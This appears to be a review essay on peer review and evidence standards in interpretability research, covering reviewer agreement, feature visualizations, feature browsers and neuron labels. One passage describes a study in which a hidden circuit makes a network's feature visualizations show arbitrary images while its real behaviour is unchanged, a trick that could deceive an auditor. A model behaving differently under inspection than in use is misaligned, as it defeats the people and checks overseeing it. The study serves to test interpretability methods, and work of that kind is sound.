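In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, reanalysed its results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the reviewers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

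| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Conflicting decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but different reviewers would have accepted a very different set of papers. They agreed least on which papers to highlight. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special attention and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

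Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement by splitting each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$. The term $f_i$ is the part of the paper's quality that all its reviewers perceive, $b_j$ is how generous or harsh reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores and estimated variances of 1.28 for $f_i$, 0.24 for $b_j$ and 1.27 for $\epsilon_{ij}$. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

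These findings are mainly about ranking. Two committees can agree that a paper's experiments are sound and still disagree about whether it is interesting enough. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about the conflicting decisions in 2021, 48% of the responses described the paper as a borderline case with no real disagreement. Some authors also put more effort into answering the reviewers who seemed friendlier, which may have skewed the comparison slightly.

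Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores were associated with more citations. However, citations measure influence, and an influential paper can still be wrong.

The 2021 experiment contains some evidence about errors. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of flaws they judged fatal. With one committee per paper, as is usual at conferences, some of those four would have been accepted.

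A better way to measure error-catching is to plant errors and count how many reviewers find. Editors at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, did this with three reports of clinical trials, adding nine major errors to each. They asked 607 reviewers to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. The average reviewer found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine, depending on the report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Several reviewers would catch more between them, but not in proportion to their number, since they would tend to notice the same obvious mistakes. The results also may not carry over to interpretability research, because clinical trials are very different from studies of neural networks.

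In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 published machine learning papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. At NeurIPS, 30.8% of papers had at least one mistake that might affect how readers understood or used the results. The researchers checked 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 83%. The checker also missed 40% of the errors they had planted to test it, so the true number may be higher. These mistakes survived peer review, but the study can't show how many others reviewers had already removed, because it has no comparison group of unreviewed papers.

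It also does not show whether an experiment works when someone reruns it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested that for 30 pieces of interpretability research, using both human evaluators and an AI agent that ran the code. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, but AI agents had produced 20 of the 30, and many of the failures were mundane, such as missing software packages. The evaluating agent agreed with the human evaluators more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, and around 45% of the time when it could not. The humans needed 2.2 hours per project on average to rerun and evaluate the work. Conference reviewers often lack the time to run an author's code, as presumably do most people who comment on a forum.

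Peer review may also be getting weaker as conferences grow. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulates reviewing at ICLR using the conference's public first-round ratings. The number of papers with ratings rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027. In the simulation, a second set of reviewers would have picked 56% of the same papers in 2023 but only 47% in 2027, when chance alone would give 32%. The study did not repeat the NeurIPS experiments, and its authors are promoting their own review system. But papers did receive fewer reviews, with about three each by early November for the 2027 conference, compared with about four in previous years.

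All this gives some support to the Distill editors' doubts about how many errors reviewers catch. Conference review would probably have caught some of the forum community's mistakes, but not reliably. It might have done more to reduce rediscovery, because a reviewer who had spent years on probes would recognise one under a new name. But a general machine learning conference might well have sent the paper to someone who didn't know the NLP literature either.

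Passing peer review does not settle who is right. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. It took a third paper to show that both explanations were partly correct and that the methods behind them had made them hard to compare.

### A partial return to academic venues

From 2023 the two communities began to mix. Mechanistic researchers submitted more work to the big machine learning conferences, and BlackboxNLP invited some of them to a panel that year, where they discussed the divide. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the workshop's founders, publicly asked them to submit to NLP venues. Most still preferred general machine learning conferences or their own workshops, including one at ICML in 2024 and another at NeurIPS in 2025. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the ACL's rules on preprints had also discouraged people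 from submitting, until the association changed them in 2024. Mechanistic papers therefore got more academic review, but often not from the people most able to recognize a rediscovered method.

NLP researchers, meanwhile, adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own work, partly because students and funders were looking for it. In their survey, Barez and colleagues now describe the once-separate groups as converging under the term, and they trace its history back to the 1980s and earlier. This is a change from popular guides, which used to start their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. The survey isn't independent confirmation of Saphra and Wiegreffe's story, however, because Saphra is a co-author of both.

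*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is the most prominent collective statement published in a reviewed journal. Its authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profits and universities including MIT and Harvard. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in September 2025, eight months after the preprint, which other researchers could already read and cite. Because the paper is a research agenda, reviewers could judge whether it described the field fairly, but their judgment is weak evidence about the individual experiments it discusses.

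No one seems to have published a count of how much the field relies on unreviewed work. Barez and colleagues come closest by printing citations to formally published research in orange and all others in green. Workshop papers are green, so some of the return to academic venues doesn't count as peer review by their standard. They warn readers not to treat green as a mark of low quality, since some of this research comes from leading organisations and may have had thorough internal review. Outsiders usually can't tell how thorough that review was.

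*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a keyword search for "mechanistic interpretability" in a scholarly database found 9 publications from 2023 and 23 from 2024. That must be a large undercount, because Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 papers from 2024 that follow up on just one paper, Anthropic's first on sparse autoencoders. Some of the missing work probably uses other terms, and some appeared in places the database doesn't cover. Anyone who relied on such a search to learn what the field had found would miss most of it.

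## Whether striking pictures count as evidence

Readers must judge more of a piece of research themselves when nobody has formally reviewed it, and in interpretability much of the evidence is visual. An interactive article may show a synthetic image that strongly activates a neuron, a grid of coloured weights or a web of labelled features. Some researchers think certain patterns are so intricate that seeing them is enough to know they are real. Others think a picture proves little until someone has used it to make a prediction that could fail.

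### The signal of structure

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah and Jermyn argue for trusting intricate patterns. They start from the field's youth, since sciences often begin with qualitative discoveries and learn to measure later. Biologists saw cells long before anyone counted white blood cells in cancer research, and chemists knew about spectral lines before Niels Bohr connected them to the behaviour of electrons. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features, so they can't be confident they are counting the right things.

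Summary statistics can also hide what matters. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet, a famous example, have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Olah and Jermyn describe a similar problem on their own team, which had tried a new penalty for training sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers realised they were misleading only after reading through the features. Olah and Jermyn also complain that some researchers define a metric, assert that it tracks an interesting property and then measure it with great care. The error bars make the work look rigorous, but they can't show whether the metric tracks the property.

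A mature science can often rely on one number because it has only a few theories to choose between. A young field first has to work out which hypotheses to consider, and a single number is little help with that. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to know why the Sun shines could have tested every available theory well and still missed nuclear physics.

Familiar displays such as line plots usually require researchers to reduce a result to one number per point. To look at millions of activations without reducing them this way, researchers need custom displays, which often have to be interactive. Olah and Jermyn compare these displays to the glassware that early chemists made for themselves. If that comparison is right, a feature browser is a scientific instrument as well as a way of presenting results.

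The note proposes judging whether a pattern is real by looking for the "signal of structure". This is structure that can't be an artefact of the measurement or come from any other source, so it must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. The approach works like an informal significance test, because the pattern is far too complex to be noise even though the observer didn't predict it.

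Olah and Jermyn add that a sufficiently striking pattern still counts as evidence even if someone hand-picked it. If chance alone would produce such a pattern in any one place with probability $p$, someone who searches $N$ places will find at least one by chance with probability at most $Np$. If $p$ is one in a trillion and the search covers 10,000 neurons, that probability is at most one in a hundred million, so the pattern is still strong evidence despite the wide search.

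However, the calculation only deals with chance, and a flaw in the method can produce the same impressive pattern every time. Nobody calculates $p$ for a picture; people judge by eye that it must be tiny. A hand-picked example can also show that something exists, but not that it is common.

### Cells, dogs, curves and heatmaps

The note's first example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope, from his *Micrographia* of 1665. The drawing was good evidence that the specimen contained rows of small boxes, because a lens can blur or distort an object but can't invent a structure like that. It gave little indication of what the boxes were. Hooke was looking at cork and saw the empty walls of dead cells, and biologists took nearly two more centuries to establish that living things are made of cells.

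In the second example, DeepDream, dog faces appear in a picture of clouds. Olah and Jermyn are surely right that the network must have learned something about how dogs look, since the faces can't have come from the clouds. The image-making procedure also has some influence on the picture. Its simplest versions produce noisy images, so researchers add rules that favour smoother, more natural-looking ones. Those rules couldn't supply a dog's face, but they could make it look cleaner than whatever the network responds to. The picture also can't show that any particular neuron is a dog detector, or that the network uses that neuron to recognise dogs.

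The curve detectors in InceptionV1, the image classifier that the original Circuits thread studied, are a stronger case. These units respond to curved edges, and the weights connecting them form an elaborate, orderly pattern. No input image is involved, so the pattern has to belong to the network. Olah and Jermyn grant that people could argue over the interpretation, "but there's clearly something there". The name "curve detector" also implies that the units will respond to curves in new images, and perhaps that the network needs them to recognise round objects. Each of those predictions needs a separate test.

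Olah and Jermyn concede the fourth example, saliency maps. Some methods that highlight important pixels produce detailed maps that mostly reproduce the original photograph's structure. When researchers gave a network random weights in a 2018 test, several methods produced nearly the same maps as before.

A map that highlights a cat's ears looks just as convincing whether the pattern came from the network or from the photograph. To rule out other sources of the pattern, researchers have to understand how the picture was made or run a control experiment. The curve-detector weights count as evidence because people know where they came from, but readers usually don't know this about an unfamiliar kind of display.

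### The demand for predictions that can fail

Four years before that note, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), two researchers at Facebook, had argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field trusted pictures too much. They warned that an evocative graphic can make people feel they understand something, whether or not the graphic is accurate. They also thought researchers too often assumed that a method faithfully showed what a model was doing, and that the examples on display represented the wider phenomenon.

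An example borrowed from the researcher Ferenc Huszár involves a neuron that responds to random static. An algorithm that searches for the input that activates the neuron most might return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Suppose each of an image's $n$ pixels varies randomly around grey, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Plain grey is the single most probable image, but a typical sample lies about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ away from it. For an image of 10,000 pixels, that is 100 standard deviations. The peak of a distribution can be very unlike its typical samples, so a picture of the input that activates a neuron most may be a bad guide to what normally activates it.

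Even an accurate label may not show what a neuron is for. Leavitt and Morcos describe a well-known neuron in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. The neuron may have been useful anyway, since other neurons might have been doing the same job, but the result shows why a neuron's interesting response is weak evidence about how the network works.

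The paper shows how to turn a vague idea into a testable one. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but they could exist without affecting how the network functions. A better prediction is that switching them off will lower accuracy. The strongest version specifies the feature, the images and how much accuracy should fall. For example, if the network relies on individual neurons that respond to curves, removing them should lower its accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should lower it most. The strongest version also includes a rival explanation, such as that the network represents curves by a pattern across many neurons, in which case removing the pattern should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

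Neither paper responds directly to the other, but each contains material for a reply. Olah and Jermyn could say that a falsifiable test of the wrong quantity is still misleading, and Leavitt and Morcos's own research may be an example. They had measured class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response differs between categories of image such as cats and buses. They found that networks could do without most of it and sometimes performed better. But cats and buses both have curves, so a curve detector might well score low on class selectivity while being very selective about curves, which someone who looked at the neuron would notice.

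Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, but they would object to stopping there. Nobody can inspect enough pictures to cover all the networks, inputs and settings that matter, and researchers may unknowingly choose examples that suit them. A picture can also act as a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they already believed. They suggest that the more intuitive a picture feels, the more sceptical its viewers should be.

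The two positions are compatible unless researchers stop investigating once they have a picture. Olah and Jermyn have the better argument on the narrow question of whether the curve-detector weights have some structure. But Leavitt and Morcos set the more appropriate standard for claims about what a structure represents or does, which are the claims most readers care about.

Some later work comes closer to that standard. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas features for California ones, they tested a prediction that could have failed. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations of vision models to be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough for researchers to change the model's behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) revisits the 2020 critique and finds that causal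 and mechanistic studies answer it better than older work, though their hypotheses are only weakly to moderately falsifiable. To do better, researchers would need stable components, interventions with predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure.

### What people learn from pictures of neurons

Leavitt and Morcos also complained that researchers seldom tested their explanations on people. In one early experiment, saliency maps had not helped people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and in another they had helped only a little.

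In October 2020, the same month as that critique, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues in Tübingen published *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, the first controlled test of whether feature visualizations help people predict activity in the middle layers of a network. They could test the method, which Olah and colleagues had published in Distill in 2017, because both it and the network, InceptionV1, were available to outsiders. They also thank Olah for answering questions on Distill's Slack channel, which suggests that the journal's open discussion helped its critics as well as its contributors.

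Each participant saw reference images for one unit, some that activated it strongly and some weakly. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one that would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the main comparison, 10 participants did the task with synthetic reference images, with ordinary photographs as references, and with no reference images. The researchers had included the ordinary photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images.

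In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) followed up with a harder task. Advocates of synthetic images had argued that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Photographs can't easily do that because features appear together. Dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear with dogs' faces. People who understand the cause should be able to predict the effect of removing it. Participants therefore saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different area, and chose the copy that would still activate the unit strongly. Guessing would again score 50%. The participants were 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each condition of the main experiment, and two of the researchers.

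| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Choosing between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs or other alternatives | 92% | 66–67% |

People who saw the synthetic images did much better than chance at the first task, so the images did carry information. But ordinary photographs worked better, and participants who saw them were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In the second task, synthetic images were no better than the alternatives and raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points compared with showing no reference images. The simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden scored 63%. The two researchers, who had designed the task and were certainly motivated, did only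 slightly better than the crowdworkers.

Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage in the first task, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but someone who wants to understand its behaviour on strange inputs might still learn more from synthetic images.

Two other results from the same study are more favourable to published pictures. In the first experiment, the 10 participants did only slightly better with units hand-picked as easy to interpret than with randomly chosen ones, and the difference could be chance. At least for this method and task, the published examples don't seem to have been very unrepresentative. In the second experiment, with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people, so readers don't seem to need special training to use such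 images. But people disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and some found them exhausting.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks, using 767 units and more than 1,900 crowdworkers. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. With photographs as references, the crowdworkers were about 80% accurate for every network, compared with 50% by chance. The newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1, the oldest network in the comparison. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network.

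The more important finding is that accuracy depended on the choice of test images. The main experiment used the photographs that activated a unit most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, which are still fairly extreme. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic reference images it dropped almost to chance. Studying a unit's strongest examples may therefore show a reader what it does when most active but little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

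The studies from 2020 to 2023 are now partly dated because they tested single units in image classifiers, and many researchers have since switched to features found by sparse autoencoders, often in language models. The two-photograph task also had a flaw. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the activation ranking. These should have given participants almost no useful information, leaving them to score 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% on one of the 2023 networks, and 46 people scored 53.6% on another. They probably worked by elimination, since the weakly activating images still showed them what the unit did not respond to. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two networks.

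Scores from the earlier studies therefore probably overstate understanding, and small differences between networks mean little. But the advantage of photographs over synthetic images doesn't seem to depend on elimination. In one of Borowski and colleagues' conditions, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and they still answered correctly more often with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%).

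Colin and colleagues replaced the old task with two new ones, using autoencoder features from six vision models. Participants studied a display much like a page in a feature browser, with a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 377 participants and about 13,400 responses.

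On the clicking task, where random clicking would score 50 out of 100, the models' median scores ranged from 71 to 86. People's descriptions also matched the images better than chance for all six models. So displays like these give people some ability to predict where a feature will appear, and blanket scepticism about them would be a mistake. However, the tasks don't show whether a model uses its features as their descriptions suggest.

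Participants felt surest about the features of DINOv2, a model from Meta, with an average confidence rating of 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 came last on the clicking task and on how well different people's descriptions agreed. This mismatch shows that a feature can feel easier to understand than it is, though six models are too few to measure how confidence and accuracy are related in general.

This is a problem for studies that simply ask people whether a feature makes sense. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students without specialist knowledge looked at features and neurons and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. Using outsiders reduced the risk that the researchers would favour their own method. But a "yes" only means that a student saw a pattern in the images, since the students never had to use the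 pattern to predict anything.

### How professionals use explanation tools

Misplaced confidence matters more when people act on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools that draw charts of a model's reasoning. The model used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the charts showed a suspicious jump in predicted income at that age.

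Participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The test was not multiple choice, so there is no chance level to compare this score with. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with the ages. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 seemed to raise income more than any other and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, but those are not reasons to think a tool is right about a particular model.

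A survey of 197 data scientists tested whether people would notice charts that were plainly wrong. About half saw charts whose labels the researchers had swapped so that the least important factors appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, so they weren't ignoring the charts. But they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and just as willing to use the model. Across all versions, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready for deployment. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

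The tools in this study explain predictions made from tables of data, and using them is quite different from reading an article about neurons. The exercise also had no real consequences. Still, the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal work, and many used the charts to explain away oddities they should have investigated. Some readers of interactive research articles probably do the same, since they too face unfamiliar displays from a source they have reason to respect.

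### Whether readers use and learn from interactive articles

These experiments all concern particular displays, and there is less evidence on interactive articles as a whole. The main review, *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020), was published in Distill itself. It lists five things the format can do: connect people with data, make systems playful, prompt readers to reflect, personalise the text and reduce mental effort. Much of the support for these claims is indirect. For instance, studies show that students learn more when they explain material back to themselves, and an interactive article can prompt its readers to do that.

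According to the review, few studies had tested whether interactive articles work, large publishers kept their reader statistics private, and laboratory results might not hold for people reading at home. One of the few public figures came from the *New York Times*, which said that only a fraction of its readers used the interactive parts of a page and suggested that designers should use fewer of them. That is consistent with Distill's own report that about 3% of readers opened a notebook when an article offered one. A year after the review, Conlen, who co-wrote it, still described a shortage of evidence about how people use such articles in practice. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) gives this as one reason writers have so little guidance on design.

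Later writers have sometimes sounded more certain. In an interview with Storybench, Hohman spoke of a "moderate boost in information retention". *ViviDoc* (2026), which presents a system for generating interactive documents, cites the review as one of two sources for its claim that empirical studies confirm significant gains in engagement and comprehension. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) similarly states that science and mathematics students learn more from interacting with dynamic models than from static material. That may well be true of students working through a lesson, but it doesn't show that the same holds for a researcher skimming a long article to decide whether to believe it.

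Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the benefit depends on what the interactive parts let people do. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) compared plain text with an interactive visualization and with "scrollytelling", in which graphics change as the reader scrolls. Readers understood the policy about equally well in all three formats, but those with the interactive visualization took substantially longer to answer questions about it.

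*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with mathematical proofs. The system translates a written proof into Lean, a language that computers can check, and links each written step to the formal version. For the theorem that $x^2 - 1$ is never prime when $x$ is an integer greater than 2, readers can move a slider to $x = 2$. The expression then equals 3, which is prime, and the page marks the steps that no longer hold. In a study with 16 participants, those who used these features gave more correct and more detailed answers than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred their descriptions of the proofs.

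The study had only sixteen participants and used short, undergraduate-level proofs. Kambhamettu and colleagues note that students liked an earlier system of annotated video proofs, but it didn't measurably improve their understanding. In the new system, unlike the videos, readers can enter their own values, including ones that break the theorem's assumptions, and see where the argument fails. Few displays in interpretability articles allow anything comparable, because readers can usually explore only the examples and measurements that the researchers computed in advance.

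## Tests of feature browsers and of how examples are chosen

A feature browser gives readers far more to look at than a printed figure could, but what they see first depends on how the examples are sorted. Most browsers start with the text or images that activate a feature most strongly. A label can fit all of those examples and still describe the rest of the feature's activity badly. Since 2021, several groups have tested how well such examples, pictures and labels match what a network does, and some have also run the same analyses on untrained networks.

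### What a feature page shows

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The examples that activate it most strongly are short passages with the active tokens marked in colour, and essentially all of them mention the bridge. The paper prints examples from the 20 passages that activate each feature most. Readers can click on a feature's number to see a larger, random set.

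Some browsers also show examples from weaker activation ranges. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a feature's highest activation into equal intervals and sampled from each. Weak examples often differ from strong ones. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature is only slightly active, for instance, the text may be about a similar bridge or another San Francisco landmark.

A page may also list the output words that a feature makes more or less likely. Bricken and colleagues could estimate this in the one-layer model they studied by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that lead to the output. A feature that responds to Arabic script made Arabic characters more likely. The autoencoder is not trained on these effects, so it is good evidence when they agree with the examples. The calculation is less reliable in a larger model, because later layers can change what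 the feature does.

Finally, the browser usually shows an automatic label. A language model writes it from some of the examples, so the label inherits any bias in how the browser chose them.

A feature's label can mislead even when it fits every top example. Suppose a browser labels a feature "thunderstorms", and all 20 of its top examples are about thunderstorms. The feature fires on 10,000 tokens in the whole text collection, but only 30% of a random sample of those tokens relate to thunderstorms, so the label fits about 3,000 of them. If the collection contains 50,000 tokens about thunderstorms, the feature fires on about 3,000 of those, or 6%, and misses the rest.

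The 30% is the feature's specificity, which is how often the label fits when the feature is active. The 6% is its sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the label fits. A reader can't work out either number from the top 20 examples. If someone picked 20 of the feature's examples at random, all of them would be about thunderstorms roughly once in 29 billion tries, so the perfect score comes from the sorting.

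A reasonable defence of looking at the top examples is that strong activations usually affect the model's output more. If the 3,000 thunderstorm tokens have an average activation of 6 and the other 7,000 an average of 1, thunderstorms account for 72% of the feature's total activity. The label is then a fair summary of what the feature mostly does, though still a poor guide to when it fires. The model must still handle most thunderstorm text in some other way.

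Real features can do much better than this. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in Bricken and colleagues' study but 81% of the tokens that activate their Arabic feature. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active. But the feature misses some Arabic text, including several cases of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead.

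### From Microscope to Neuronpedia

OpenAI's Microscope, which opened in 2020, collected feature visualizations for the neurons of eight image networks. Readers could look up any neuron, including ones that no paper had discussed. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and released a viewer for them. Later that year Bricken and colleagues published a browser for sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. It covers 90 dictionaries of these features, and readers can sort the features at random or see every feature that is active in a given text.

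Each of these tools displayed its makers' own results. Neuronpedia, which Lin and Bloom announced in March 2024 as a platform for autoencoder research, hosts features from many research groups. Readers can type in their own text to see whether a feature activates, which lets them test its label on cases the original researchers never considered.

Open browsing lets critics investigate questions that a paper leaves out. In the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outsider tested whether autoencoders find important features consistently. Templeton and colleagues had trained three autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and published lists of features that might matter for safety. The outsider took 22 such features from the smallest autoencoder and looked for related ones in the largest, which has 32 times as many features, but only seven reappeared.

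The count depends on one reader's judgement about which features are related, and a larger dictionary can split one concept into several narrower features. But nobody could have made the count from a handful of printed examples. Templeton and colleagues also found that even their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all. So a reader who searches a browser for a concept and finds nothing shouldn't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

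### Themes that depend on the dataset

The first of the controlled tests grew out of a failed attempt to interpret neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, one of the company's language models. In a set of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the same neuron's top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

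The researchers then ran a larger test with two controls. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron. The control sets contained either the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary combination of neurons) or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from but not whether the sentences were random. Two people judged every set.

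| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as real neurons did, so a common theme in the top examples is weak evidence that a network uses a neuron, or any other direction, to represent that theme. The themes also changed with the text. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

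Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the problem mostly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences from one dataset that lie furthest in any direction therefore tend to be close together, so they have something in common. Annotators also contributed to the problem, with one reporting about one pattern for every two sets and another averaging more than one per set.

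The study also found some directions with a stable meaning. For 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs examined, the word became steadily more or less common in a single dataset as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance would barely produce a rate that high in one dataset, let alone in all four.

These results come from whole sentences in one fairly old model, and they may not fully apply to autoencoder features, which are trained to be active only rarely. Still, browser makers could address the problem with little effort by showing examples from several kinds of text and including some random directions for comparison.

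### Pictures that don't match behaviour

Researchers had a similar worry about feature visualizations, the synthetic images that fill Microscope. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first showed that someone with access to a network could make these images show almost anything. They took a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and added a small circuit with a detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualization with 99.5% accuracy. When the network receives a photograph, the altered unit responds to feathers as usual. During visualization, the detector switches the unit to a different signal, which produces a picture of a doughnut.

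The researchers could also make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. When they altered every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical pictures without changing that network's accuracy.

A developer might use such a trick to deceive an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues grant that this may rarely be plausible. Their more important test used an unaltered InceptionV1. If the synthetic picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as a photograph of a cat does. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic pictures scored about 0 in the first two-thirds of the network's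 layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

This test covered only last-layer units, whose correct labels are known, so it doesn't show that pictures of curve detectors and other middle-layer units have the same problem.

The study also includes a mathematical argument. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's response to an image $x$. An ideal visualization tells a viewer which images produce the highest and lowest responses, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The viewer could ignore the pictures and always guess a response halfway between the two, and the error would never exceed

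$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of using the pictures can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit, there could be another with exactly the same extreme images and very different responses to everything else. This is the worst case, and typical units are evidently not that unpredictable, since people in the Tübingen experiments predicted responses from such pictures better than chance. But the proof means that better ways of making the pictures can't remove the need for other evidence. The researchers recommend using the pictures to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always showing real examples alongside them.

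### Tests of automatic labels

Labels are easier to test than pictures, because a label implies which inputs should activate the neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the best labels that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI's viewer. OpenAI had scored each label by asking GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activity from the label alone and comparing the predictions with the real activity. The researchers drew their 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, that scored 0.8 or higher.

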